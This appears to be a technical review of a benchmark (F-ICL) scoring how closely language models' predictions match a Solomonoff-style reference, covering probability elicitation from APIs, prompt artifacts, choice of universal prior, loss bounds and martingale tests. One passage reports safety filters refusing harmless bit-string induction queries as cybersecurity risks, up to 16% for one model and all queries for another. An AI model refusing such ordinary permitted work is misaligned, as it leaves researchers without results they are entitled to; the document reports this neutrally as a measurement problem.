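The output 0101 contains two 0s and two 1s, so the order-0 predictor gives a probability of 2.5/5, or 50%, that the next bit is 0. The order-1 predictor counts only what followed the earlier 1, which was a 0, so it gives a probability of 1.5/2, or 75%. Neither predictor accounts for which program might have produced the output. For induction tasks, Ozelim and Zenil apply the same counting to the example outputs, joined end to end.

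The following table compares these predictors with several models on the same scale. Two of the other predictors, the frequency table and the pooled reference, contain information taken directly from the F reference. The frequency table gives the reference's average probabilities over all tasks and ignores the question, the examples and the position. The pooled reference uses a separate average for each number of examples or revealed bits.

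| Predictor | Score | Built from the F reference? |
|---|---|---|
| F reference | 1.00 | Yes |
| Pooled reference | 0.73 | Yes |
| Frequency table | 0.60 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.51 | No |
| Keystroke reference | 0.50 | No |
| Order-1 counts | 0.45 | No |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.43 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | No |
| Order-0 counts | 0.41 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | No |

Ozelim and Zenil conclude that the models' probabilities are at the level of simple symbol counts. On continuation tasks, the two counting predictors had average divergences from the reference of 0.38 and 0.29 bits, and the panel's average at each position ranged from 0.29 to 0.50 bits. But two predictors can be equally far from the reference and still disagree with each other. Showing that a model behaves like a symbol counter would require comparing its predictions directly with the counter's. Their suggestion that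 the models resemble a machine without loops more than they resemble F would also need a direct comparison.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives separate evidence that simple counting can be hard to beat. In its benchmark, language models must learn simple, randomly generated languages from a prompt, so they are unlikely to have seen the same problems before. They did worse than n-gram predictors, which only match short runs of symbols. The benchmark measures success at the task and uses no reference distribution, so it avoids the problem of equal distances. The models' lower scores also suggest that they weren't simply counting, since a model that counted well would have matched the n-gram predictors. The results concern models available by early 2025.

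The frequency table poses a harder problem for interpreting F-ICL because it scores 0.60, higher than every language model, without making any inference. A model could raise its score considerably by learning how often F's outputs begin with each symbol or end at each position, without learning to infer a rule. A prompt that doesn't describe F gives a model no way to learn these frequencies, so part of the models' shortfall comes from lacking them, and the score doesn't separate that part from errors in reasoning.

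F-ICL also lacks a positive control, which would be a predictor that has no access to the reference but is known to infer rules well. Apart from gpt-oss-20b, which scored slightly above ½, everything that scored above ½ used the reference itself. Without such a control, nobody knows how a good reasoner with a different prior would score. It might score 0.9, which would make the models' results a clear failure, or it might also score below ½.

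Ozelim and Zenil propose training a network on the outputs of random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with a related language. Small transformers have come very close to the exact answer on other tasks, so a network trained on F might well score close to 1. This would show that a learner can reach a high score from data alone. But the network would have learned F's prior as well as the method of inference, so its score wouldn't show how well a sound reasoner with an ordinary language model's prior should do.

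## Reading a probability distribution out of a deployed model

A fidelity score requires a model's probabilities, but a deployed model normally returns only text. Researchers can read the token probabilities, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its probabilities. F-ICL uses token probabilities, which many commercial services don't supply.

### What each method costs

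Suppose a model's next token will be 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%. Some services return the natural logarithm of each likely token's probability, called its log-probability. Here the log-probability of 1 is −0.357, and e^(−0.357) is about 0.70, or 70%. One call is enough, because the model already calculates these numbers when it generates a token.

Probabilities are harder to read when an answer spans several tokens. For models that split the answer 23 into two tokens, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability of 2 by the probability that 3 follows it. It counts 2 as a complete answer only if the reply then ends, since the 2 could also be the start of 20 or 23. Because services usually return only a few alternatives, it also checks that the valid answers among the five most likely tokens have a total probability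 of at least 90%. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 runs of the model.

Repeated sampling works with any service, but it takes many calls. With 100 calls, the estimate of a 70% probability has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. An answer with a probability of 1% would appear about ten times in a thousand calls, and any count from four to sixteen would be unsurprising. Sampling error also inflates the measured divergence from a reference. Even if a model matched a fair coin exactly, samples of ten draws would have an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.02 bits from the fair coin.

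Samples also depend on the temperature, T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the model in the example would answer "1" in 98.6% of calls, and only a temperature of 1 would preserve the original 70%.

Asking the model to state its probabilities takes a single call and lets the model reason first, but the stated numbers may not match the probabilities behind its choices. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews evidence that stated confidence is often too high, lies mostly between 80% and 100%, and is usually a multiple of five. Asking for probabilities over all candidate answers improved calibration on several datasets but worsened it on others.

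Rounding alone would do little harm to a fidelity score, but overconfidence is a much larger risk. In the earlier continuation example, rounding the reference probabilities of 8.1%, 4.6% and 87.3% to 10%, 5% and 85% produces a divergence of only about 0.001 bits.

### The methods disagree

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* compares two of the methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using destinations for flights from Indianapolis. Repeatedly asking for one destination gave almost the same answer each time, while asking for a distribution spread the probability widely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two results was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1, so the low temperature explains little of the gap. The two prompts also elicit different things, because a model that always names its top choice can still assign substantial probability to other destinations.

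*BehaviorBench* (2026) compares sampled and stated distributions with human behaviour on nine tasks. The stated distributions tended to be closer to the human data, although the models ranked in broadly the same order under both methods. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated distributions because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found them closer to survey results than token probabilities or a series of samples written in one reply. Token probabilities are usually concentrated on fewer answers than human opinion is.

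These studies show which method best describes a population, but a model can describe how opinions vary without being uncertain about its own answer. Studies of confidence in factual answers are less consistent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that different earlier studies favoured stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among samples. It also finds that the better method can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

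*Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities models state with their token probabilities on difficult science questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods gave similar trends on 191 questions, but token probabilities varied more. With GPT-5.2, the median of the study's main fitted coefficient was about 1.06 for stated probabilities and 0.80 for token probabilities, though this test had only 30 questions. Results from different methods are therefore not interchangeable, because a fidelity score depends on both the model and the method used to read its probabilities.

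### Which companies provide token probabilities

Ozelim and Zenil tested four companies' services in July 2026:

| Company | Token probabilities in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Available for GPT-4-era models, and for GPT-5.1 and later with reasoning off; not for the original GPT-5 |
| Google | Available for Gemini 2.5 but not for later generations |
| xAI | None; the service accepted the request but left them out |
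| Anthropic | None; its main interface has never had the option |

Access to token probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models has since narrowed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't supply token probabilities.

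Even where the option exists, it may not work reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives with reasoning off. One user later found that the same kind of request worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its smaller version. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request also required the answer to follow a fixed format.

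Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 before requests began to fail. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply said that the service was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

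Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability option as ignored, so developers can include it in a request but won't get probabilities back. For Claude 4.7 and newer models, the service also rejects temperatures below 1, so researchers can't use a low temperature to make answers more repeatable.

When a deployed model's token probabilities aren't available, researchers have to use samples of its output or the probabilities it gives in its written answers. If the model's weights are open, they can get the token probabilities by running it on their own computers.

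### Missing symbols and merged digits

A service may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which may not include all three symbols F-ICL needs (0, 1 and the full stop). F-ICL gives each missing symbol a probability of about one in a billion, so two missing symbols get the same value. This happened on every continuation prediction for two unrelated base models, so their scores were identical.

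Ozelim and Zenil fixed the affected local runs by requesting more alternatives. Most of the 19 repeated runs changed by less than 0.01 bits, but the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B fell from 0.34 to 0.31. Ozelim and Zenil couldn't do the same for commercial services, where up to 17% of a run's predictions still have such ties. The ties slightly improve a run's score, and they affect 10.9% of predictions for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o but only 0.3% for the next OpenAI model, which is another reason to doubt the apparent decline in fidelity across OpenAI's releases.

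Merged digits create a different gap. Some models have a single token for "01", and F-ICL's usual method ignores its probability because it looks only for the separate tokens 0 and 1. As a check, Ozelim and Zenil counted every token by its first character, so that "01" added to the probability of 0. The divergence on continuation tasks hardly changed:

| Model | Separate tokens only, bits | First character, bits |
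|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.399 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.334 | 0.338 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.408 | 0.413 |

Merged digits are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, at least for models that divide text in similar ways. The problem does not arise in induction tasks, because F-ICL feeds each candidate output to the model one bit at a time.

### When a broken prompt raises the score

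Ozelim and Zenil also tested five open models with different prompt formats, using 50 continuation tasks for each. Rewording the instruction changed the score by at most 0.04. Changing the symbol that marks the end of an output had a much larger effect. This marker mattered in four of the five models, and for Qwen3.5 4B, replacing the full stop with an x reduced the divergence from 0.469 to 0.229 bits.

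The lower divergence may not be an improvement. An even split among the three symbols would have a divergence of 0.189 bits on these tasks. The x may have reduced confusion about where an output ends, or it may have made the reading less informative. Ozelim and Zenil didn't repeat the full panel with another marker, so the main continuation results depend on the full stop.

The chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, had a clearer effect. Each model expects its own template. Using a generic one raised the fidelity score by as much as 0.26, but the accuracy of the four affected models fell from 26–46% to 0–11%. Three of the models then had a divergence of 0.189 bits, exactly what an even split would give. With the correct templates, the five models' divergences ranged from 0.333 to 0.668 bits, so an even split, which contains no information,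 appeared closer to the reference than a working reading did.

This fault raises scores, so it can't explain why the panel scored so low. But it makes a gain in fidelity hard to interpret without checking accuracy and looking for even splits. At least one improvement was real. Removing the chat markers altogether raised Ministral-3's score by 0.09 and slightly raised its accuracy.

### Empty replies, refusals and reruns

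Empty replies also make accuracy hard to measure. Six commercial runs returned empty replies to more than half of the requests for an answer, and Ozelim and Zenil left the accuracy of those runs out of the results. Counting empty replies as wrong answers can reverse a comparison. In one test, the commercial version of gpt-oss-20b returned nothing for 52% of the questions. With those counted as wrong, its overall accuracy was 24%, compared with 27% for a local copy. On the questions that both versions answered, the commercial version was right 50% of the time and the local copy 24%.

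Safety filters also removed answers. Claude Fable 5's filter refused 16% of the induction queries as cybersecurity risks, although they contained only plain strings of bits. Refusals peaked at 35 of 120 tasks when the prompt had four examples. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only one of 1,080 queries, while Claude Opus 5 refused all 27 in a trial run, so Ozelim and Zenil couldn't test it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly warns that misuse filters on GPT-5.6 may block some legitimate work.

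Refusals can distort a comparison if they remove the harder questions, so Ozelim and Zenil compared models on the 108 final questions that Fable 5 had answered. Fable 5 was correct on 99% of them, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 95% and GPT-5.6 on 91%. Fable 5's lead therefore did not come from skipping questions that the others found difficult.

When Ozelim and Zenil sent 898 identical prompts to Fable 5 a second time, hours later, 86% of the answers matched. Random sampling or an unannounced change to the service could explain the differences. We would also expect some variation from an uncertain model. If a model gave one answer a probability of 92% and another 8%, two independent samples would agree about 85% of the time. Two runs are too few to estimate the probabilities for each question, and doing many runs would amount to repeated sampling.

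### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model may reach different answers depending on the reasoning it writes first. The probability of an answer from the full system is

P(answer | prompt) = sum over reasoning texts r of P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r).

With reasoning off, F-ICL measures the probability of an answer without reasoning text, which may be very different from its probability after reasoning. Telling the model to reason step by step doesn't solve this if the test still reads the first token, because that token may begin an explanation instead of giving a bit. In Ozelim and Zenil's prompt test, such an instruction lowered the score of four of the five models by up to 0.136.

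Token probabilities taken after the reasoning can reflect the answer one run reached rather than how often the model reaches each answer. Suppose a model continues 2, 4, 8 with 16 in 80% of its runs and with 14 in the other 20%. Once a run has settled on 14, the token probability of 14 may be close to 100%, so finding the 80–20 split would require many runs.

If the model calculated the split correctly each time but always gave the likelier answer, 16, even many runs would not reveal it. Asking for probabilities after the reasoning avoids this problem, and Filbry and colleagues found near-exact posteriors in ProteinWorld this way.

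Asking a model to state its probabilities would also take far fewer calls than estimating them by sampling. F-ICL's continuation tasks contain 1,736 distinct prompts, so stated probabilities would require 1,736 calls per model, while taking 100 samples of each prompt would require 173,600. Researchers could check the stated probabilities on a small set of questions by asking the model to choose between bets. This would test whether the model's statements agree with its choices, but not whether either matches the reference distribution.

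GPT-5.6 Sol's fidelity score of 0.33 therefore doesn't show what the model can infer when it reasons. Reasoning might help it find rules that fit the examples and notice when more than one fits, but the model still couldn't work out the F reference's weights, because the prompt doesn't include them.

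## Whether the choice of prior decides the result

A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly could still get a low fidelity score if its prior differs from the one that Ozelim and Zenil built from machine F. Solomonoff's theory does not single out F as the right machine, and the prompt contains no reference to F. If these two facts explain most of the gap, the scores are weak evidence about whether language models infer rules.

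### How far the machine can move a prediction

Algorithmic information theory has a standard reply to worries about the choice of machine. A universal machine can run a program written for any other machine, as long as an interpreter comes first to translate the instructions. Let K_U(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces the string s on machine U. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

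|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c for every string s.

By the invariance theorem, the lengths of a string's shortest programs on two universal machines differ by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on the string. This constant is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed to translate between the machines. It hardly matters for long strings. If c is 100 bits, the two lengths differ by at most 0.0001 bits per symbol for a string of a million bits, but they could differ by 12.5 bits per symbol for a string of eight bits.

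F-ICL uses short strings and short programs. A program of 13 instructions takes 37 bits, less than five characters of ordinary text. The mirrored machine adds one bit, and the code for running time adds as many as 17 bits in the continuation tasks. Ozelim and Zenil accept that an interpreter could easily be as long as these programs, so the invariance theorem doesn't rule out that a different machine would give a substantially different reference distribution.

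A difference of a few bits in program length can change a prediction. In the 2, 4, 8 example, doubling had four times the weight of the circle formula, as if its program were two bits shorter. On a machine where the circle formula's program is two bits shorter instead, the probability of 16 falls from 80% to 20%. In one of the models' worst results, the F reference gave the correct output an average probability of 99.9% after eight examples, and the models gave it 58%. For a single question with those figures, the odds differ by a factor of about 720, or 9.5 bits. A prior under which the rival programs were 9.5 bits shorter relative to the correct one would account for the whole difference.

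According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be optimal in any environment, given a suitable universal machine. Ozelim and Zenil state the result for predictors. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the version most relevant here, that a universal prior can take any shape on sequences of a fixed finite length.

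A simple construction shows why. Take any predictor that a computer can run, such as a language model, and mix it with Solomonoff's prior:

new prior = (1 − 2^(−20)) × the model's predictor + 2^(−20) × Solomonoff's prior.

The new prior still gives some weight to every program, so it is also universal. But Solomonoff's part starts with only about a millionth of the weight, so on any sequence to which the model assigns a probability of at least one in a thousand, the new prior's next prediction differs from the model's by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The same construction works for a foil that copies the most similar example. Copying is therefore close to optimal over short sequences under some universal prior, although nobody would choose that prior except to get this result.

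Sterkenburg (2026) makes a similar point about real systems in *Solomonoff induction*, which draws on his 2018 thesis. For any prediction method a computer can run, some universal machine makes that method an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction therefore means little until someone specifies the machine.

Sterkenburg's chapter also explains why the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds in the long run because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and this is true whichever universal machine supplies the weights. Preferring one machine needs a separate argument, which Sterkenburg thinks would look much like an argument for a particular prior. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*,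 the averages produce the same class of priors as single machines do, so we would have to choose the weights on the machines instead.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that anyone who relies on a computable approximation can't defend their choice of prior by saying that different universal priors converge as evidence accumulates, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the full theory. F-ICL uses such an approximation. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the stricter view that a result counts as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. For example, on every universal machine, another 1 becomes almost certain after a long enough run of 1s. GPT-5.6 Sol's fidelity score of 0.33 does not hold for every universal machine, and Ozelim and Zenil agree that their scores have meaning only relative to their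 own machine and conventions.

### A prior that the prompt leaves out

The prompts mention only "a fixed program", so the model has to use its own prior about what such a program does.

Suppose a reasoner assumes that programs usually output whole eight-bit bytes and that all bytes are equally likely. In the earlier continuation example, with input 10 and output 01 so far, this reasoner gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each and the end 0%. The F reference gives the end 87.3%. The divergence is 0.72 bits, which corresponds to a score of 0.12 for that prediction, even though the reasoner updated correctly.

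In their introduction, Ozelim and Zenil accept that the gap reflects both a model's prior and how the model updates it. Their abstract is less careful and presents the score as a measure of the prior already encoded in a model's probabilities. Only a prediction made before the model sees any evidence reflects the prior alone, and most of the scored predictions come later.

The obvious control is to tell the model what F is. Ozelim and Zenil propose comparing three prompts:

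- the current prompt
- a prompt that describes the machine, the weights and the limits
- a prompt that adds how they selected the tasks

They haven't run this experiment. In their revised paper, they also withdraw an earlier suggestion that their tests of prompt wording had covered the question. Those tests changed the phrasing and format but never described F.

A sharp rise in scores after telling models the prior would show that the prior caused much of the gap. Continued low scores would be harder to interpret, because a model that answers immediately can't work through 86 million programs. In ProteinWorld, where the prompt states the prior exactly, newer models came close to the right probabilities only when they could reason first. A fair experiment would need to let models reason and preferably run code.

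### Changing the length limit and the machine

Raising the limit from six instructions to 13 barely changed the F reference on the induction tasks or the models' scores. When Ozelim and Zenil rescored every stored induction prediction against the 13-instruction reference, the runs kept almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.975, and their scores changed by 0.015 on average. Four runs crossed the midpoint, and all of them had been within 0.02 of it.

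This is good evidence that the exact limit doesn't matter for these tasks. It is a weak test of the prior, though, because both references use the same machine and give most of their initial weight to the same few short programs. A prior that favored short Python programs would still differ from both.

Some apparent changes of machine would not test whether the choice of prior decides the result. If the symbols for "flip the bit" and "move right" swapped meanings, every program would have a counterpart of the same length that did the same thing, so all the probabilities would stay the same. Ozelim and Zenil point out that a real test needs a different instruction set, a different way of handling input and output, or a different family of machines.

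They do have evidence from another family of machines. The Coding Theorem Method, which Zenil helped to develop, runs every small Turing machine of a given size and counts how often each string comes out, treating more frequent strings as simpler. If one in 1,024 of the halting machines produces a certain string, its estimated complexity is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. For all strings of up to 12 bits, these estimates have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the description lengths from the mirrored version of F. Without the mirroring, the correlation is 0.79 to 0.81, so removing F's preference for zeros made its description lengths agree better with the Turing machine estimates.

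The agreement makes it unlikely that F's ranking of strings is entirely idiosyncratic. But individual predictions could still differ greatly, because each bit of description length changes a weight by a factor of two. If the description lengths had a standard deviation of 5 bits, a correlation of 0.92 would still leave typical errors of about 2 bits, enough to change the odds fourfold. Some of the correlation may also come from string length, since longer strings tend to need longer descriptions on any machine.

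More importantly, the comparison covers strings that machines produce from a blank tape, whereas F-ICL needs the probability of an output given an input and a set of examples. Nobody has published a table of such probabilities for the other machines. Ozelim and Zenil describe the two checks as bracketing the objection, since one varies the length limit on F and the other varies the machine, but neither check gives a fidelity score under another machine. Calculating that score would require a new reference distribution, but the models' stored answers could be reused.

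### A limit on total loss

Ozelim and Zenil's other reply uses a limit that applies to every Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses make definite predictions, so it doesn't require choosing the rival prior. If the predictor gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of w, its total log-loss over the sequence is at most −log₂ w bits.

The proof takes two steps. Log-loss adds up over a sequence in the same way that probabilities multiply, so the total loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence in advance. That probability is the total weight of all the hypotheses that produce the sequence. The true hypothesis is one of them, so

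probability of the whole sequence ≥ w, and total loss ≤ −log₂ w.

The three-rule example shows the limit at work. Suppose the circle formula, with a prior of 0.15, is the true rule.

| Next number | Probability given to it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 75% | 0.42 |
| 14 | 20% | 2.32 |
| 22 and all later numbers | 100% | 0 |

The total loss equals −log₂ 0.15, or about 2.74 bits. A smaller prior would have allowed a larger loss, but any positive prior sets a finite limit. A predictor that lost half a bit per symbol forever therefore couldn't be a Bayesian predictor with the truth among its hypotheses.

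A similar limit applies to comparisons between predictors. Sterkenburg proves that, on any sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. If a rival prior includes the F reference with a weight of 1/1,024, its total loss is therefore at most 10 bits higher than the F reference's. Neither limit assumes that the tasks are typical draws from the prior, so both hold despite how Ozelim and Zenil selected their tasks.

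These limits apply to the continuation tasks, where each symbol becomes evidence for the next prediction. Losses were calculated for 80 runs on 300 outputs, and each pairing of a run with an output is called a path.

| Quantity | Paths over 10 bits | Paths over 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 86.7% | 39.3% |
| Loss on the bits alone | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Largest excess over the F reference's loss | 29.6% | 18.6% |

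The second row separates predicting whether the next symbol is 0 or 1 from predicting whether the output ends. Suppose a model gives 10% to 0, 30% to 1 and 60% to the end, and the next symbol is 1. The total loss is −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. Of this, 1.32 bits come from giving only 40% to the output continuing, and 0.42 bits from giving only three quarters of that 40% to 1. The difference between the first two rows shows that much of the loss comes from models' trouble predicting where an output ends.

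A total loss above 10 bits is compatible with many ordinary priors, so the figure of 86.7% is less damaging than it sounds. Such a loss means that any Bayesian account of the model must give the true hypothesis a prior weight below 1/1,024, but F itself gives less than that to every individual program of three or more instructions. The F reference also loses about 17 bits per output on average in these tasks, and random typing loses more than 10 bits on half of them, because it loses at least 11 on every output of six bits or more.

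The smaller figure for the bits is harder to dismiss. A predictor that split its probability evenly between 0 and 1 would lose one bit per digit, so at most 8 bits on these outputs. On 26.1% of paths the models lost more than 10 bits, so they must have put high probability on wrong digits. A strong preference for simple outputs could also cause this, because Ozelim and Zenil deliberately included complex ones. Simply not knowing F can't explain it, because a reasoner who knows nothing about F can still split the probability evenly.

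### Why nine symbols can't exclude every prior

The longest outputs in the test have eight bits and an end symbol. Any predictor that never gives the correct symbol a probability of zero has a finite loss over these nine symbols, and a small enough prior weight on the truth allows that loss. For example, a loss of 40 bits only requires a weight of 2^(−40) or less.

A Bayesian predictor can reproduce a model's nine predictions almost exactly if its prior gives nearly all the weight to hypotheses that behave like the model for nine symbols, and a tiny weight to the true program. The true program would dominate the predictions only after the test has ended. Such a prior looks contrived, but excluding it requires a judgement about which priors are reasonable, and the bound was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

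A longer sequence could provide better evidence, because a fixed limit on total loss forces later losses towards zero. Ozelim and Zenil looked for early signs of this decline by dividing the loss on symbols five to eight by the loss on the first four. A ratio near 0 suggests that the loss is approaching zero, and a ratio near 1 that it continues at the same rate. The ratio was 0.75 for the total loss and 0.42 for the loss on the bits alone. They conclude that the loss on the bits is already approaching zero, as it should for a Bayesian predictor.

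That conclusion is doubtful, because an output that has ended adds no further loss. The test has equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight bits, so the first four symbols contain 3.8 bits on average and the next four contain 1.7. A predictor that learned nothing and always gave 0 and 1 equal probability would have a ratio of 0.43, almost the same as the models' 0.42. Random typing would have a ratio of 0.58 for the total loss. The models' ratio of 0.75 is higher, mainly because their losses on the end symbol don't decline.

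The induction tasks can't fill the gap in their present form. F-ICL tests the model on the same held-out input after each new example and never reveals the answer, so the losses don't come from a single growing sequence. Ozelim and Zenil propose asking the model to predict each example's output before showing it. The same limits would then apply to the induction tasks, but this method needs 3,422 different prompts, and the stored results they checked contained only two of them.

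### Putting background knowledge into the machine

In their September 2026 paper, Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute notion of simplicity exists and propose that the machine should include everything the predictor already knows.

A learner might see that a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and the same number of them give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19 also fits and gives 9. Experience with earlier functions doesn't settle the matter, because predicting the next function from earlier ones is the same problem. Every learner therefore needs a preference that doesn't come from the data.

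Ebtekar and colleagues base this preference on accessibility. Information is more accessible to a predictor if a shorter instruction is enough to obtain it. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it on a computer with internet access, and a reader who has memorised the play needs only its title. They represent the information a predictor can already access as a store, q, that programs can consult. The prior then favours programs that are short when they can use q.

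Their main theorem compares the resulting predictor, M^q, with any rival predictor p on any sequence x:

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ (information in p about x that q lacks) + a constant.

The information term is the number of bits by which access to p would reduce M^q's loss on x. A rival that contains next year's sports results could beat M^q by a wide margin, but nobody can build one today. A rival made from public code and data contains little that q doesn't, so it can't do much better than M^q. The choice of machine also seems to matter less, because q already contains, for example, a Python interpreter, and a program that needs Python only has to point to it.

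Rathmanner and Hutter suggested in 2011 that placing existing knowledge before a short sequence would largely remove the dependence on the choice of universal machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) reports that Solomonoff found what he considered an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information.

However, the proposal undermines F-ICL instead of defending it. F contains no background knowledge, while a language model has learned from a vast amount of code and text. By Ebtekar and colleagues' standard, the model should start from the programs that its knowledge makes accessible, and those include far more Python programs than five-instruction tape programs. We would therefore expect even a model that reasoned well to be far from F.

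The proposal also doesn't supply a replacement reference. No computer can calculate M^q, and two models with different training data would have different stores. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a good choice of underlying machine can keep the theorem's constant small, but a few bits matter in tests this short. Specifying one of a million equally accessible interpreters takes about 20 bits, more than twice the 9.5 bits that could explain the models' doubt after eight examples. The theorem also limits only the difference in total loss, while fidelity compares the probabilities themselves.

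Even if researchers agreed on the store of background data, they would still have to choose how a predictor uses it. Suppose the background is a long run of 0s. A predictor that treats the next symbol as part of the same sequence gives almost all the probability to another 0, while one that treats it as the start of a new problem, with the run available for reference, still gives 1 a substantial probability. Ebtekar and colleagues defend both approaches, for different purposes. A prompt given to a language model could be either a continuation of its training text or a new problem, so the theory permits two different priors for the same model.

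Their argument supports running the missing disclosure experiment, in which the prompt describes F and its weights. The description would become part of the model's background knowledge, so a model that understood it would have good reason to use F's prior instead of its own.

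## Tests that check a model's predictions against each other

In Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts about Taiwan, the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 123%. No prior allows this, so Filbry and colleagues could call the forecasts inconsistent without a reference distribution. Other consistency tests also check whether a model's outputs have a property that every Bayesian predictor of a certain kind must have. Researchers don't need to choose the right prior for these tests, but they still have to assume what kind of Bayesian predictor the model should be.

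### Why predictions should not drift

For some data, order carries no information. Someone who treats coin flips as independent, with an unknown bias, should give heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. A predictor is exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. Every Bayesian predictor based on these assumptions is exchangeable, whatever its prior, because under each possible bias the probability of a sequence depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. De Finetti proved the converse, that under mild conditions any exchangeable predictor is equivalent to a Bayesian one with some prior.

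Exchangeability has a consequence that is easier to test:

1. Swapping the next two flips doesn't change the probability of the whole sequence, so heads must be as likely on the flip after next as on the next flip.
2. The probability of heads on the flip after next is the average of the predictions the predictor would make after seeing the next flip, weighted by the probability of each result.
3. The current prediction must therefore equal that average.

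P(heads | data) = P(heads | data) × P(heads | data, then heads) + P(tails | data) × P(heads | data, then tails).

The martingale property requires a reasoner's current prediction to equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. After seven heads in ten flips, a reasoner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The weighted average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. A reasoner with a strong prior that the coin is fair would give heads 52% after the same flips, but would also satisfy the property exactly.

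*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether a language model's predictions change, on average, after it is given data it generated itself. The paper gives the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the other 50. The generated results add no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for a real patient. If they do, the model is using its own output as evidence.

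### Where the models drifted

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of observations, had it generate a continuation many times, and calculated three statistics:

- The average difference between earlier and later generated values should be close to zero.
- A generated value should be as strongly related to values several steps later as to the next one.
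- The spread of the estimates from different continuations should shrink at the Bayesian rate as the prompt gets longer.

For the two drift statistics, a Bayesian predictor gave the range in which 95% of results would fall by chance. With 50 coin flips in the prompt, the choice of prior hardly mattered. Changing from a uniform prior to one that strongly favoured one side moved the range by only about 0.0001.

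| Data | Observations in the prompt | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Draws from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

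In the coin experiment, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank too slowly as the number of flips increased. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude from these results that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The results rule out exact agreement with an exchangeable Bayesian predictor, but long continuations are a harsh test of approximate agreement. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers.

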